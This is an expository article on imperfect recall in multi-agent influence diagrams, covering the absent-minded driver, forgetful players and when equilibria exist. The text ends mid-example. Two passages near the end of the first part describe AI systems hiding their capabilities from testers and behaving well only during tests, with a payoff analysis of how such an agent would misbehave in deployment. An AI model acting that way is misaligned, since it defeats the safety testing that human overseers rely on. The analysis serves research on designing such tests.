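# Imperfect recall in multi-agent influence diagrams: how causal games model agents that forget

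## Multi-agent influence diagrams and the research program behind them

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that represents a game, a situation in which several agents make decisions and each agent's outcome depends on what the others do. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) extended these diagrams to agents that forget what they saw or did earlier, or forget whether they have acted at all. They showed that games with such agents can lack the usual kind of equilibrium, introduced other kinds that always exist, and worked out how hard the solutions are to compute.

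Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree, known as the extensive form. Each branching point is a move by a player or by chance, and positions that a player cannot tell apart form an "information set". A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) builds instead on the Bayesian network, a diagram of random variables with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it. An influence diagram adds one agent's decisions and payoffs to such a network, and Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the idea to several agents in 2003.

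### The taxi game

Fox and colleagues introduce the model with an example about an autonomous taxi. The taxi knows whether it has passed its quota of journeys (Q) and decides whether to offer Alice a discount (T). Alice sees the price and decides whether to accept the journey (A). The taxi aims to make a profit, but to keep unnecessary taxis off the road, the municipality penalizes it if it is below the quota and Alice declines. Alice's payoff depends only on the price and her choice.

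Q is a chance variable, so nature sets its value. T and A are decision variables, one for each agent. Each agent also has a utility variable, U_T for the taxi and U_A for Alice, whose value is a number determined by its "parents", the variables with arrows into it. An arrow into a chance or utility variable represents dependence, as in a Bayesian network, but an arrow into a decision represents information, because the parents of a decision are exactly what the agent observes when it decides. There are arrows from Q to T and from T to A, but none from Q to A, because Alice does not know about the quota. The tree for the same game would need four positions at which Alice moves, grouped into two information sets.

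To complete the MAID, the modeller supplies a conditional probability distribution for every chance and utility variable, given its parents. The decisions stay blank, because filling them in is up to the agents. A decision rule does this for one decision: it gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules. Once every agent has a policy, the MAID becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, and the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

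Pr(q, t, a) = Pr(q) · π_T(t | q) · π_A(a | t)

Here π_T and π_A are the two decision rules. The taxi's expected utility is the average of its payoff under this distribution:

EU_taxi = Σ Pr(q) · π_T(t | q) · π_A(a | t) · U_T(q, t, a)

with the sum running over all values of q, t and a. An agent with several utility variables adds up their expectations. The product form also saves space. A full table over three yes-or-no variables needs seven numbers and the factors here need five, which is no great gain, but the full table doubles in size with every new variable, while the factors stay small as long as no variable has many parents.

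A pure policy fixes one action for each situation the agent can face. The taxi has four pure policies: always offer the discount, never offer it, offer it only below the quota, or offer it only above. A behavioural policy randomises independently at each decision, so the taxi might offer a discount 80% of the time below the quota and 10% of the time above it. A mixed policy randomises once, before play begins, to choose a pure policy for the whole game. The difference between behavioural and mixed policies doesn't matter in the taxi game, since each agent moves only once. It can matter when an agent makes two decisions, because a mixed policy can correlate the two actions even if the agent cannot see the first when choosing the second.

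A set of policies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative policy σ_i,

EU_i(π_i, π_others) ≥ EU_i(σ_i, π_others)

### Mechanised graphs and strategic relevance

The diagram so far does not show how the agents arrive at their decision rules. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds this with a mechanised graph, in which every variable gets one extra parent, a mechanism node, that represents the variable's distribution. For a decision, the mechanism node is the decision rule. For a chance or utility variable, it holds the parameters that the modeller supplied. The taxi game therefore has five ordinary variables and five mechanism nodes. Further arrows run from mechanism nodes into decision rules and show what an agent has to take into account when it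 chooses that rule.

Koller and Milch's notion of strategic relevance determines where those arrows go. One decision rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can change which choice of the second is best. Hammond and his co-authors extended the notion to the other mechanisms. More exactly, a mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if, for some setting of all the mechanisms, the rule is optimal but can stop being optimal when that mechanism alone changes. The definition excludes cases where the rule fails to be optimal only at observations that have probability zero.

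In the taxi game, Alice's rule is relevant to the taxi's because whether a discount is worth offering depends on whether she would refuse the full price. The taxi's rule is not relevant to Alice's, since she sees the price and her payoff depends only on the price and her own choice. The probability of being over the quota is irrelevant to the taxi's rule, since the taxi observes the quota before it decides. That leaves three arrows between mechanisms: two into the taxi's rule, from Alice's rule and the taxi's own payoff parameters, and one into Alice's rule, from her own payoff parameters. One can therefore solve the game by first finding Alice's best response to each price and then the taxi's best offer.

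Koller and Milch devised a test called s-reachability that finds these arrows from the graph alone, without calculating payoffs. It starts from the graph with mechanism nodes attached but no arrows among them. The test holds fixed the decision and everything the agent observes there, then checks whether an open path still connects the mechanism to any of the agent's payoffs downstream of the decision. Fixing a variable blocks a path if the variable is in the middle of a chain or at a fork, where two arrows leave it, but opens the path if two arrows meet there. The test finds every relevant mechanism, and any mechanism it picks out is relevant for at least some choice of probabilities and payoffs. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

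A second game illustrates the less intuitive case, in which arrows meet. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, uses a job market as its running example. A worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees the degree but not the temperament decides whether to hire. The firm cares about temperament, and what it can infer from a degree depends on which workers choose to get one, so the worker's rule is relevant to the firm's. In the graph, the arrows from the worker's rule and from temperament meet at the degree. Because the firm observes the degree, a path opens from the worker's rule through temperament to the firm's payoff. The firm's rule is also relevant to the worker's, so the two rules form a cycle, which the ordinary graph of a MAID cannot contain.

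Which arrows appear also depends on what one assumes about rationality. Koller and Milch's notion suits agents that choose well even in situations that never come up. Fox shows that if the agents merely play best responses to one another, the job-market game gains an arrow because the proportion of hard-working people becomes relevant to the worker's rule. This happens because a best response may prescribe anything for a temperament that never occurs.

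### Perfect and sufficient recall

An agent has perfect recall if at every decision it knows all its earlier observations and actions. In a MAID, this means that the agent's decisions can be ordered D_1, …, D_m so that, whenever D_j comes before D_k, both D_j and all of its parents are parents of D_k. The taxi and Alice trivially have perfect recall because each makes only one decision. If the taxi later had to decide whether to wait for another passenger, perfect recall would require arrows into that decision from both Q and T.

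Perfect information is the same condition applied to the decisions of all the agents together. The taxi game lacks it, because the taxi observes Q and Alice does not. (The thesis sets a higher bar, under which an agent must also know every chance event upstream of its decision. Someone with a single decision who sees a weather forecast, but not the weather behind it, has perfect information by the 2023 definition and lacks it by the thesis's.)

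The mechanised graph lets us define weaker conditions. An agent has *sufficient recall* if the arrows among its own decision rules form no cycle, and a game has *sufficient information* if the arrows among all the agents' decision rules form no cycle. The taxi game has both. The job-market game lacks sufficient information but has sufficient recall, since each agent has only one decision rule. A computer can check either condition quickly.

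Perfect recall implies sufficient recall, but an agent can forget something and still have sufficient recall. For example, an agent might see a coin, act, and then act again, remembering its first action but not the coin, so it lacks perfect recall. If the coin affects the payoff only through the agent's actions, the best second action, given the first, is the same whatever rule produced the first. The second rule is then relevant to the first, but not the reverse, so the agent has sufficient recall. Fox uses a game like this to prove that sufficient recall is strictly the weaker condition. If the payoff depended directly on the coin, the agent would have to infer from its first action how the coin had probably landed. The best choice of each rule would then depend on the other, and the agent would lack sufficient recall too.

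Earlier work on MAIDs assumed at least sufficient recall because this guarantees a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. Koller and Milch's algorithm solves a game piece by piece, in an order determined by the relevance arrows, and Fox points out that their proof that it succeeds assumes sufficient recall. When two rules of the same agent depend on each other, the arrows don't determine which to solve first.

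*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) lists many AI formalisms besides MAIDs that assume perfect recall, including influence diagrams and Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice. It also supports dropping the assumption for artificial agents, because a modeller can know exactly what such an agent will remember, which is rarely true of people. Fox and colleagues consider cases such as teams whose members cannot fully communicate and policies that respond only to the current state of the world. Deleting arrows from the diagram is not enough to handle these cases, because the definition of sufficient recall assumes that every decision has its own rule, and an agent that cannot tell whether it has already acted does not fit that assumption.

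### The causal incentives program

The Causal Incentives Working Group lists the 2023 paper among its publications and notes that it won the best paper award at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. The group uses causal models to understand agents and their incentives, with the aim of designing safe and fair AI. Koller and Milch, by contrast, introduced MAIDs to write games down compactly and solve them faster.

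The group began with single agents. A causal influence diagram is an influence diagram whose arrows represent cause and effect, and the group's early papers used these diagrams to study what an AI system's objective and surroundings give it reason to do. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, explain the idea with a man deciding whether to water his lawn. Knowing the weather forecast helps him decide, but knowing whether the newspaper has arrived doesn't. He has reason to control how green the grass is, because it lies on a causal path from his decision to his payoff. He might like to control the weather too, but no causal path leads to it from anything he can do. This approach appeals to safety researchers because they can read all of this off the graph without knowing how the agent works inside. They can use the same analysis to ask whether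 a system has an incentive to manipulate its users or tamper with its own reward.

Real systems make many decisions among other agents, which makes the method hard to apply. Everitt and colleagues describe two workarounds. The first is to hold every decision but one fixed, but real policies adapt: an adversary who learns that I have more information may become more cautious. The second is to treat a whole policy as a single decision, but this works only for a lone agent and obscures which decision an incentive belongs to. They want a theory that needs neither workaround, and they name modelling forgetfulness and absent-mindedness as one step towards it.

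In 2021, Hammond, Fox and three co-authors defined subgames for MAIDs, which are parts of a game that can be solved on their own. Hammond and colleagues then introduced causal games, which are MAIDs with causal arrows. One can use a causal game to answer questions about interventions, and a more detailed version to answer counterfactual questions as well. Because a game may have several equilibria, one might ask whether setting a variable to some value would raise an agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The results on imperfect recall also apply to causal games.

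When a model includes agents, the effect of an intervention depends on who knows about it. Suppose the municipality forces Alice to accept every journey. If the taxi learns of this before choosing its rule, it can stop offering discounts; otherwise it carries on as before. Earlier work allowed only interventions that every agent sees in advance or that none does. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) let each agent see its own subset of the interventions. They proved that any intervention can be built from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable. They apply this to designing taxes and rewards that steer self-interested agents.

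Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, dropped a different assumption, that all the agents agree on which game they are playing. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, but the system believes the test is for dangerous capabilities and so hides what it can do. The human can see the system's true capabilities and declines to deploy it whenever they are high. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the game as either of them understands it.

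Of this later work, Fox's own thesis makes the clearest use of the imperfect-recall results, giving them a chapter and adding further proofs. The 2024 papers on the group's list take up other questions, such as how to define intention and whether robust agents must learn causal models of the world. Foxabbott and colleagues return to perfect recall to prove that their games have equilibria, and they do not cite the 2023 paper. This is only one paper, but it suggests that perfect recall is still the convenient default. Applications of causal game theory as a whole also remain limited, according to *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), a review aimed at practitioners, which points to how hard researchers find such models to understand and implement.

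## Two kinds of forgetting and the absent-minded driver

An agent that forgets what it did and an agent that forgets whether it has acted at all can have the same ordinary graph, because an information arrow is missing in both cases. Fox and colleagues distinguish them using the mechanised graph, where they treat each arrow from a decision-rule node to a decision as one independent draw from that rule. If the rule is "exit with probability 1/3", two arrows from its node mean that the agent draws twice, with a one-third chance of "exit" each time, and the first result does not affect the second.

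Formally, an agent has imperfect recall if, however one orders its decisions, some later decision D_k lacks an arrow from an earlier decision D_j or from one of D_j's parents. The agent is *forgetful* if such a D_j and D_k have different decision rules, and *absent-minded* if one of its rule nodes has arrows to more than one decision. An agent with three decisions can be both if two of them share a rule and the third has its own.

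Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same actions and the same possible observations. A rule is like a table with a row for each possible observation, and the same table has to fit both decisions. Perfect recall rules out absent-mindedness because the agent always observes more at the later of two decisions, so its table has more rows.

In a game tree, absent-mindedness means that two positions on the same path lie in the same information set. The player must pass through one to reach the other but cannot tell which one it is at. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) named the phenomenon and introduced its standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

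### One rule for two junctions

A driver sits in a bar, planning her trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If she passes both, she ends up at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, she cannot remember whether she has already passed one, and she knows this about herself. She is not allowed outside help, such as a note on the dashboard. Her memory need not be bad in the ordinary sense. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone with a perfect mental picture of every exit might still fail to work out that the one ahead is the 17th.

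As a MAID, the game has two decisions, D_1 and D_2, with no information arrows into either, and one rule node with an arrow to each. (D_2 takes a value even if the driver has already left the highway at D_1, but the payoff then ignores it.) Let p be the probability of exiting at a junction. She gets home with probability (1 − p)p and reaches the motel with probability (1 − p)², so her expected payoff is

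4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = (1 − p)(1 + 3p)

This peaks at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each junction gives 1.25, more than either of her pure policies, always exiting (0) and always continuing (1).

Randomising once before the trip doesn't help. She would draw one of the two pure policies and follow it at both junctions, so she would never get home and her average payoff would lie between 0 and 1. To get home, she has to act differently at two junctions she cannot tell apart, which is possible only if she randomises separately at each one.

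Suppose now that one junction has a petrol station, so the driver can use a separate rule at each. She still keeps no record of what she did at the first. She continues at the first junction, exits at the second and gets 4. She is forgetful by the definition above, because there is no arrow from D_1 to D_2, but this does not lower her payoff. The drop from 4 to 4/3 comes entirely from having to use the same rule at both junctions.

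### The puzzle at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver can want to change her plan once she is on the road. If she has no way to randomise, her best plan is to continue at every junction, for a payoff of 1. That plan takes her through both junctions, so when she reaches one, she assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Exiting now seems to be worth half of 4, which is 2, so she wants to drop the plan, even though she has learned only what she expected to learn and her preferences haven't changed. But if she then reasons that she is a driver who exits, she must be at the first junction, so she should continue after all.

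The problem remains when she can randomise. If she exits with probability 1/3, she reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so over many trips 3/5 of her visits to a junction are visits to the first. Write α for this probability, and suppose she thinks that by changing p now she changes it at both junctions. If she is at the first, she expects (1 − p)(1 + 3p), just as she did in the bar. If she is at the second, she expects 4p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 3p. The weighted average is

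α(1 − p)(1 + 3p) + (1 − α)(1 + 3p) = (1 + 3p)(1 − αp)

With α = 3/5, this peaks at p = 2/3, where it is worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who exited with probability 2/3 at every junction would average only 1 per trip, the same as one who never exits. She would also reach the second junction less often, so her belief would change. Only p = 5/9 is stable under this reasoning, because a driver who plans to exit with that probability forms a belief that makes 5/9 her best choice. It yields about 1.19 per trip, which is still less than 4/3.

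In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there was any paradox. On their view, a driver at one junction controls only what she does there, though she knows she will reason the same way at the other. She should therefore compare exiting now with continuing now, taking as given that she exits with probability 1/3 at the other junction. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If she continues from the first junction, she can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and if she continues from the second she gets 1, so continuing is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. She is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan. No other value of p passes this test.

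Piccione and Rubinstein had already made this calculation in their original paper, where they thanked Aumann for discussions, but they did not think it settled the matter. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why a driver should regard a change of mind as a one-off when identical circumstances will come up again. They also held that the paradox is strongest for a driver who cannot randomise. If she controls only her present choice, no plan is stable. If she plans to continue, exiting now has an expected payoff of 2, against 1 for continuing. If she plans to exit, she must be at the first junction, and continuing once would get her home. (Each paper contains a slip. The original at one point gives the optimal chance of exiting as 2/3, which is the chance of continuing, and the reply at one point gives 5/9 as the chance of continuing, when it is the chance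 of exiting.)

Wei Dai, in a forum post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lists this among the drawbacks of the approach and asks why the driver doesn't simply recompute the best plan at each junction and follow it. I find it hard to see what she would lose by that. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that she ought to stick to the plan, but they doubt whether maximising expected payoff at the junction can justify doing so.

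Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, instead questioned the 3/5, arguing that the paradox arises only for "thirders". The label comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, remembers no earlier waking, and must give the probability that the coin landed heads. Thirders count wakings and answer 1/3, while halfers answer 1/2. When the driver counts visits to junctions, a trip through both counts twice. She could instead count trips. Every trip reaches a junction, so being at one rules out no trip, and the three possible endings keep the probabilities they had in the bar. Her expected payoff is then (1 − p)(1 + 3p) again, and she keeps p = 1/3 even if she thinks she is changing p at both junctions at once.

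Piccione and Rubinstein considered counting by trips and thought that the puzzle survived it. The puzzle does survive if the driver converts the count into a probability of being at the first junction, which is 2/3 under the plan, and keeps that probability fixed while she varies p. She would then choose 7/12. The puzzle disappears only if she lets the probability of each whole trip change with p.

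They also objected that someone who counts by trips can be led into a losing bet. Suppose a coin sends her down a left-hand road with one junction or a right-hand road with two, and all three junctions look alike. She thinks it 50% likely that she is on the left, so at each junction she accepts a bet that pays $1.10 if she is and costs $1 if she isn't. On the right-hand road she takes the bet twice and loses $2. But she accepts only if she treats each acceptance as a separate event. If she assumes that she will accept at both junctions, she expects to lose money on average and refuses.

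### Causal and evidential selves

Whether a driver's reasoning is consistent thus depends on how she combines a belief about where she is with a view of what her choice changes. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, connect the two views of choice with two established decision theories. They use a *multiselves* equilibrium, in which a separate self handles each information set and picks the best action there, taking the agent's actions at other information sets as given. An absent-minded agent can visit the same information set more than once, so one must also decide whether a deviation at one visit extends to the others. In causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count, so the agent deviates once. In evidential decision theory, the choice is evidence of what the agent does whenever it is in that situation, so it deviates at every visit. Aumann's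 driver reasons causally, and the driver who resets p at both junctions reasons evidentially.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and his co-authors pair causal decision theory with counting visits and evidential decision theory with counting trips. With either pairing, a plan that was best when the driver chose it in the bar is still an equilibrium on the road. The driver who arrives at 2/3 mixes the pairings by counting visits but assuming that her deviation happens at every intersection.

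An equilibrium need not be a good plan, however. Tewolde and colleagues describe a highway with three junctions where the only payoff, 6, comes from continuing twice and then exiting. A driver who always exits gets nothing. If she considers continuing just this once, she expects to exit at the next junction and still get nothing, so always exiting is a causal equilibrium. It isn't an evidential one, because tossing a coin at every junction would give her 0.75 on average. (The best she can do is 8/9, by continuing two times out of three.)

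Evidential selves can also settle on a suboptimal policy if there are several of them. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and has forgotten its first choice when it makes the second. It gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and nothing otherwise. If it goes left both times, neither self gains by switching alone.

In the MAID version of the driver's problem, Fox and colleagues cite Aumann's approach when they give her a single rule node. But to get an expected utility of 4/3, they choose the shared rule that maximises expected utility over the whole trip, which is the planning problem she faced in the bar. Nash equilibrium in a MAID also matches the planning approach, because an agent that deviates changes its policy, and so changes every draw from a shared rule. For this driver, both Aumann's approach and planning lead to an exit probability of 1/3. On the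 three-junction highway they give different answers, and the Nash definition matches the planning approach.

In the mechanised graph, the disagreement is over whether to change D_1 alone, which leaves D_2 as it was, or the rule node, which changes both. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use mechanised graphs to tell decision theories apart. Their work bears on how the driver should reason at a junction, but the definition of absent-mindedness doesn't depend on it.

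### Where forgetting arises

The "player" in a game may be an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times, an idea Piccione and Rubinstein trace to a 1957 paper by John Isbell. If its members can't communicate fully, the organisation has imperfect recall even if each of them has an excellent memory. In Fox and colleagues' terms, a team is forgetful when a member doesn't know what teammates saw or did, and absent-minded when a member doesn't know whether they have acted at all.

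A team can sometimes achieve more if its members can have different instructions. Itzhak Gilboa recast the driver as two agents, each equally likely to come first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both behave alike, the only equilibrium is to exit with probability 1/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein note in their reply that there is another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the exit home. A single driver cannot do this, and neither can two copies of one program with nothing to tell them apart.

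Modellers often impose forgetting on the agents in Markov games. In these games, several agents act at each time step, and the current state and their actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Researchers often have each agent learn a *memoryless stationary policy*, which depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. The agent then uses the same rule at every step, which makes it absent-minded. Fox and colleagues remark that an infinite-horizon Markov game may have no Nash equilibrium in such policies because of this absent-mindedness, although one is guaranteed if agents can use a different rule at each step. Their results cover only finite games, and the remark doesn't hold for every infinite-horizon game. Game theorists have known since the 1960s that an equilibrium in memoryless stationary policies always exists if there are finitely many states and actions,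 everyone sees the state and future payoffs are discounted.

Designers of AI systems sometimes make agents forget on purpose to save computation. Programs for very large games such as poker work on a simplified version of the game. If a program drops unimportant details of the past, it can represent the present in more detail with the same amount of computation. The first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on this technique.

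Privacy is another reason to build agents that forget. One example is a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it is not allowed to store information about them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, add a medical system that looks for blood donors. People will be reluctant to reveal their HIV status unless the system deletes what it learns about those it turns down. To study such cases, the researchers built a version of the game Battleship in which the player remembers its hits but forgets which other squares it has tried.

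The same paper also models safety testing, where the agent's forgetting serves the tester. An agent that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions. The test therefore has to look like the real world, and the agent must not remember whether it has already acted in a simulation. This puts the agent in the position of the driver. In one of their examples, an agent with bad aims gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed, 1 for behaving well once deployed, and nothing if it misbehaves in a test. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs another with the same probability, up to a maximum of two. If g is the probability that the agent behaves well each time it acts, its expected payoff is

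(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25)(10 − 9g)

The first bracket is the agent's chance of reaching deployment, and the second is its expected payoff once deployed. The agent's best g is about 0.55, which gives a payoff of about 2.4. An agent that could tell tests from deployment would pass every test, misbehave in deployment and get 10. More testing makes misbehaviour less attractive. If the tester always ran n tests, the payoff would be gⁿ(10 − 9g), and the agent's best g would be 10n/(9(n + 1)), capped at 1. With nine or more tests, the agent would therefore do best by always behaving well.

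## Why equilibria can vanish and how mixed policies restore them

An agent that plays alone always has a best policy, however much it forgets. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) explain why in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*. The agent's expected payoff varies continuously with the probabilities it chooses, and those probabilities range over a closed and bounded set, so some policy achieves the maximum payoff. When there is an opponent who reacts, forgetting can leave the game without any Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, as well as lower payoffs.

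### Two games of matching pennies

Fox and colleagues show this with two variants of matching pennies. In the ordinary game, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Bob pays Alice 1 if the coins match, and Alice pays Bob 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on game day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two moves agree, the usual payoffs apply. Otherwise, he forfeits and pays Alice 1, whatever she chose.

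Absent-minded Bob starts with his coin heads up and decides whether to turn it over. If he turns it, he sees tails and knows that he has moved. If he leaves it, he still sees heads, cannot remember whether he has already decided, and decides again. Turning the coin at this point carries a penalty of 2, which goes to Alice. Otherwise the usual payoffs apply to the final state of the coins.

Both games have the same ordinary graph, in which Alice has one decision, A, and Bob has two, B_1 and B_2, with no information arrow between them. But forgetful Bob has a separate rule node for each decision, while absent-minded Bob has a single rule node for both.

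Take forgetful Bob first. Let x be the probability that Alice plays heads, and let p and q be the probabilities that Bob chooses heads in advance and on game day. His expected payoff is

EU_Bob = (1 − 2x)(p + q − 1) − (p + q − 2pq)

where the last bracket is his chance of forfeiting. If Alice favours heads even slightly, Bob's only best reply is tails both times, but then she would do better to play tails. The same goes, the other way round, if she favours tails. That leaves a 50-50 Alice, against whom the first term vanishes and Bob simply loses his chance of forfeiting. He can get this down to zero in only two ways, by always choosing heads at both decisions or always choosing tails at both. Alice can exploit either policy by matching it, so she would not stay at 50-50, and there is no equilibrium.

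Bob needs his two decisions to be consistent with each other and unpredictable to Alice, but two separate coin tosses can't achieve both. If he tosses a fair coin at each decision, he forfeits half the time and averages −0.5. This is the best average he can guarantee against an Alice who knows his policy, whereas Alice can only guarantee that he averages no more than 0. These two numbers would be equal in an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so this game has no equilibrium when Bob randomizes each decision separately.

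For absent-minded Bob, let p be the probability that he leaves the coin alone each time he decides. He leaves it twice with probability p², turns it straight away with probability 1 − p, and leaves it and then turns it with probability p(1 − p). From the game tree,

EU_Bob = (1 − 2x)(p² + p − 1) − 2p(1 − p)

The coefficient of p² is 3 − 2x, which is at least 1. The payoff is therefore a curve that bends upwards, with its highest point at one end, so Bob's best reply is always to leave the coin for certain or to turn it for certain. Alice can match either one, and Bob would then want to switch. Against a 50-50 Alice both pure policies are worth 0, and leaving the coin half the time is again worth −0.5. (The paper puts the penalty at 2 when it describes the game, but at 1 and then 10 in the proof, which also has Alice indifferent when p² = (1 − p)², where the tree gives p² = 1 − p. The conclusion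 holds for all three penalties.)

*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) uses the same argument for an absent-minded driver fleeing a policeman. He can wait for her at the first exit or further along the highway, and a camera catches her if she leaves at the second exit. Her payoff is also convex in the probability that she continues, so she never gains by randomising, and he can anticipate either of her pure policies. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) had already given a counterexample for forgetful players.

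### Why the usual existence proof fails

The standard proof that a Nash equilibrium exists applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the function that takes a set of policies, one per agent, and returns all the best replies to it. A fixed point of this function is a Nash equilibrium, because every agent's policy is among its best replies to the others. The theorem guarantees a fixed point under certain conditions, one of which is that the best replies always form a convex set, meaning that everything between any two best replies is also a best reply.

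This condition fails for both Bobs. Forgetful Bob's policy is a pair (p, q). Against a 50-50 Alice, (1, 1) and (0, 0) are both best replies with a payoff of 0, but their midpoint (½, ½) has a payoff of −0.5. The two pure policies never lead to a forfeit, but averaging their probabilities at each decision makes one possible. The same problem arises for absent-minded Bob with p = 0 and p = 1, because two independent draws from the same rule can differ.

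A game can have an equilibrium even if there is a gap in the set of best replies, because Kakutani's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives an exact condition for two-player games in which players forget only their own actions and are never absent-minded. Such a game has a behavioural equilibrium if and only if the same game with the players' memories restored has an equilibrium in which each player acts the same way at all the positions that player would otherwise confuse. In every equilibrium of Bob's game with his memory restored, he tosses a coin in advance and then confirms the result, heads after heads and tails after tails. Forgetful Bob cannot do this, so the original game has no behavioural equilibrium.

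### One coin toss for the whole game

Bob's problem disappears if he can toss a single coin before play and follow it at both decisions. This is a mixed policy that puts probability ½ on each of his consistent pure policies. He never forfeits and Alice cannot predict him, so if she also plays 50-50, neither can gain by changing policy. Forgetful Bob can guarantee an average of 0 instead of −0.5. The same toss works for absent-minded Bob, who uses it to choose between leaving the game's coin alone both times and turning it straight away.

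Fox and colleagues represent the toss with an extra variable, the correlation node C, which has its own rule node and an arrow to each of Bob's decisions. Each value of C is a policy. C is a decision variable because Bob chooses its distribution, and B_1 and B_2 remain decisions because he also chooses how to act on each value of C. In a mixed policy, the value of C is a pure policy drawn at random, and B_1 and B_2 follow it without further randomness.

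In a *behavioural mixture*, an agent randomises at both stages, first using C to choose among behavioural policies and then drawing an action at each decision. If C always takes the same value, the mixture is an ordinary behavioural policy. The mechanised graph has a node for each point at which the agent randomises, whereas a game tree leaves the timing implicit.

The kind of forgetting determines which kind of randomising is useful. Fox and colleagues prove that, with the other agents' policies fixed, an agent that is not absent-minded always has a pure policy at least as good as any behavioural one. Such an agent randomises at most once for each decision, so its expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one decision, and it loses nothing by moving all the probability to the best action there. Repeating this for each decision makes the policy pure. Piccione and Rubinstein give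 the single-player version, which they credit to Isbell. Forgetful Bob therefore has no reason to randomise against an Alice whose policy he knows, and does so only to stop her from predicting him.

The argument breaks down for an absent-minded agent because using the same rule at two decisions can put products such as p(1 − p) into its expected payoff. Suppose the agent earns 1 only when two draws from the same rule give two different actions in a particular order. Every pure policy then earns 0, but any policy that gives both actions positive probability has a positive expected payoff. Fox and colleagues use this construction to prove that whenever an agent is absent-minded across two decisions that can affect its payoff, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes a behavioural policy better than every pure one, as in the driver's highway example.

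Mixed and behavioural policies are interchangeable under perfect recall. To imitate a mixed policy with a behavioural one, the agent chooses each action with the probability the mixed policy gives it, conditional on everything the agent has seen and done so far. Forgetful Bob cannot do this on game day because he doesn't remember what he would need to condition on. He can still imitate any behavioural policy with a mixed one by making all his random choices in advance. For absent-minded agents, a policy of either kind may have no equivalent of the other kind. Harold Kuhn proved the equivalence for game trees in 1953. He also showed that it requires perfect recall, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) recounts.

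### Which games are sure to have an equilibrium

Fox and colleagues collect three guarantees:

| Condition on the game | Equilibrium that must exist |
|---|---|
| Sufficient information | In pure policies |
| Sufficient recall | In behavioural policies |
| None | In mixed policies |

With sufficient information, we can order the decision rules so that each depends only on rules already solved. At each step, one agent chooses a rule for one decision, so some pure rule is best, and we can fix it and treat that decision as a chance variable from then on. This is why the taxi game has a pure equilibrium. With sufficient recall, the rules may form cycles, but no cycle contains two rules of the same agent. We can therefore solve the rules in groups in which each agent chooses at most one rule, and the usual existence proof applies to each group. This guarantee covers the job-market game. The result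 for mixed policies follows from Nash's theorem because a finite game has finitely many pure policies, so we can treat each one as a single action in a large table.

Forgetful Bob fails the test for sufficient recall, as he should, because the best rule for each of his decisions depends on the rule for the other. Absent-minded Bob has only one rule node, so his rules cannot form a cycle. He therefore passes the test under a literal reading of the definition, even though his game has no behavioural equilibrium. The driver would also pass the test for sufficient information, although her best policy isn't pure. Fox and colleagues avoid the contradiction by assuming, in a footnote to the definition, that each rule governs a single decision. Anyone who checks a model by computer would need to test for shared rules first.

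In the thesis, Fox separates the existence of an equilibrium from Kuhn's equivalence. The example is again the agent that sees a coin, acts twice and has sufficient recall even though it forgets the coin in between. Suppose it mixes equally between two pure policies:

- choose *a* on heads and *not-a* on tails, then *b* after *a* and *not-b* after *not-a*
- choose *a* whatever the coin shows, then *not-b* whatever came before

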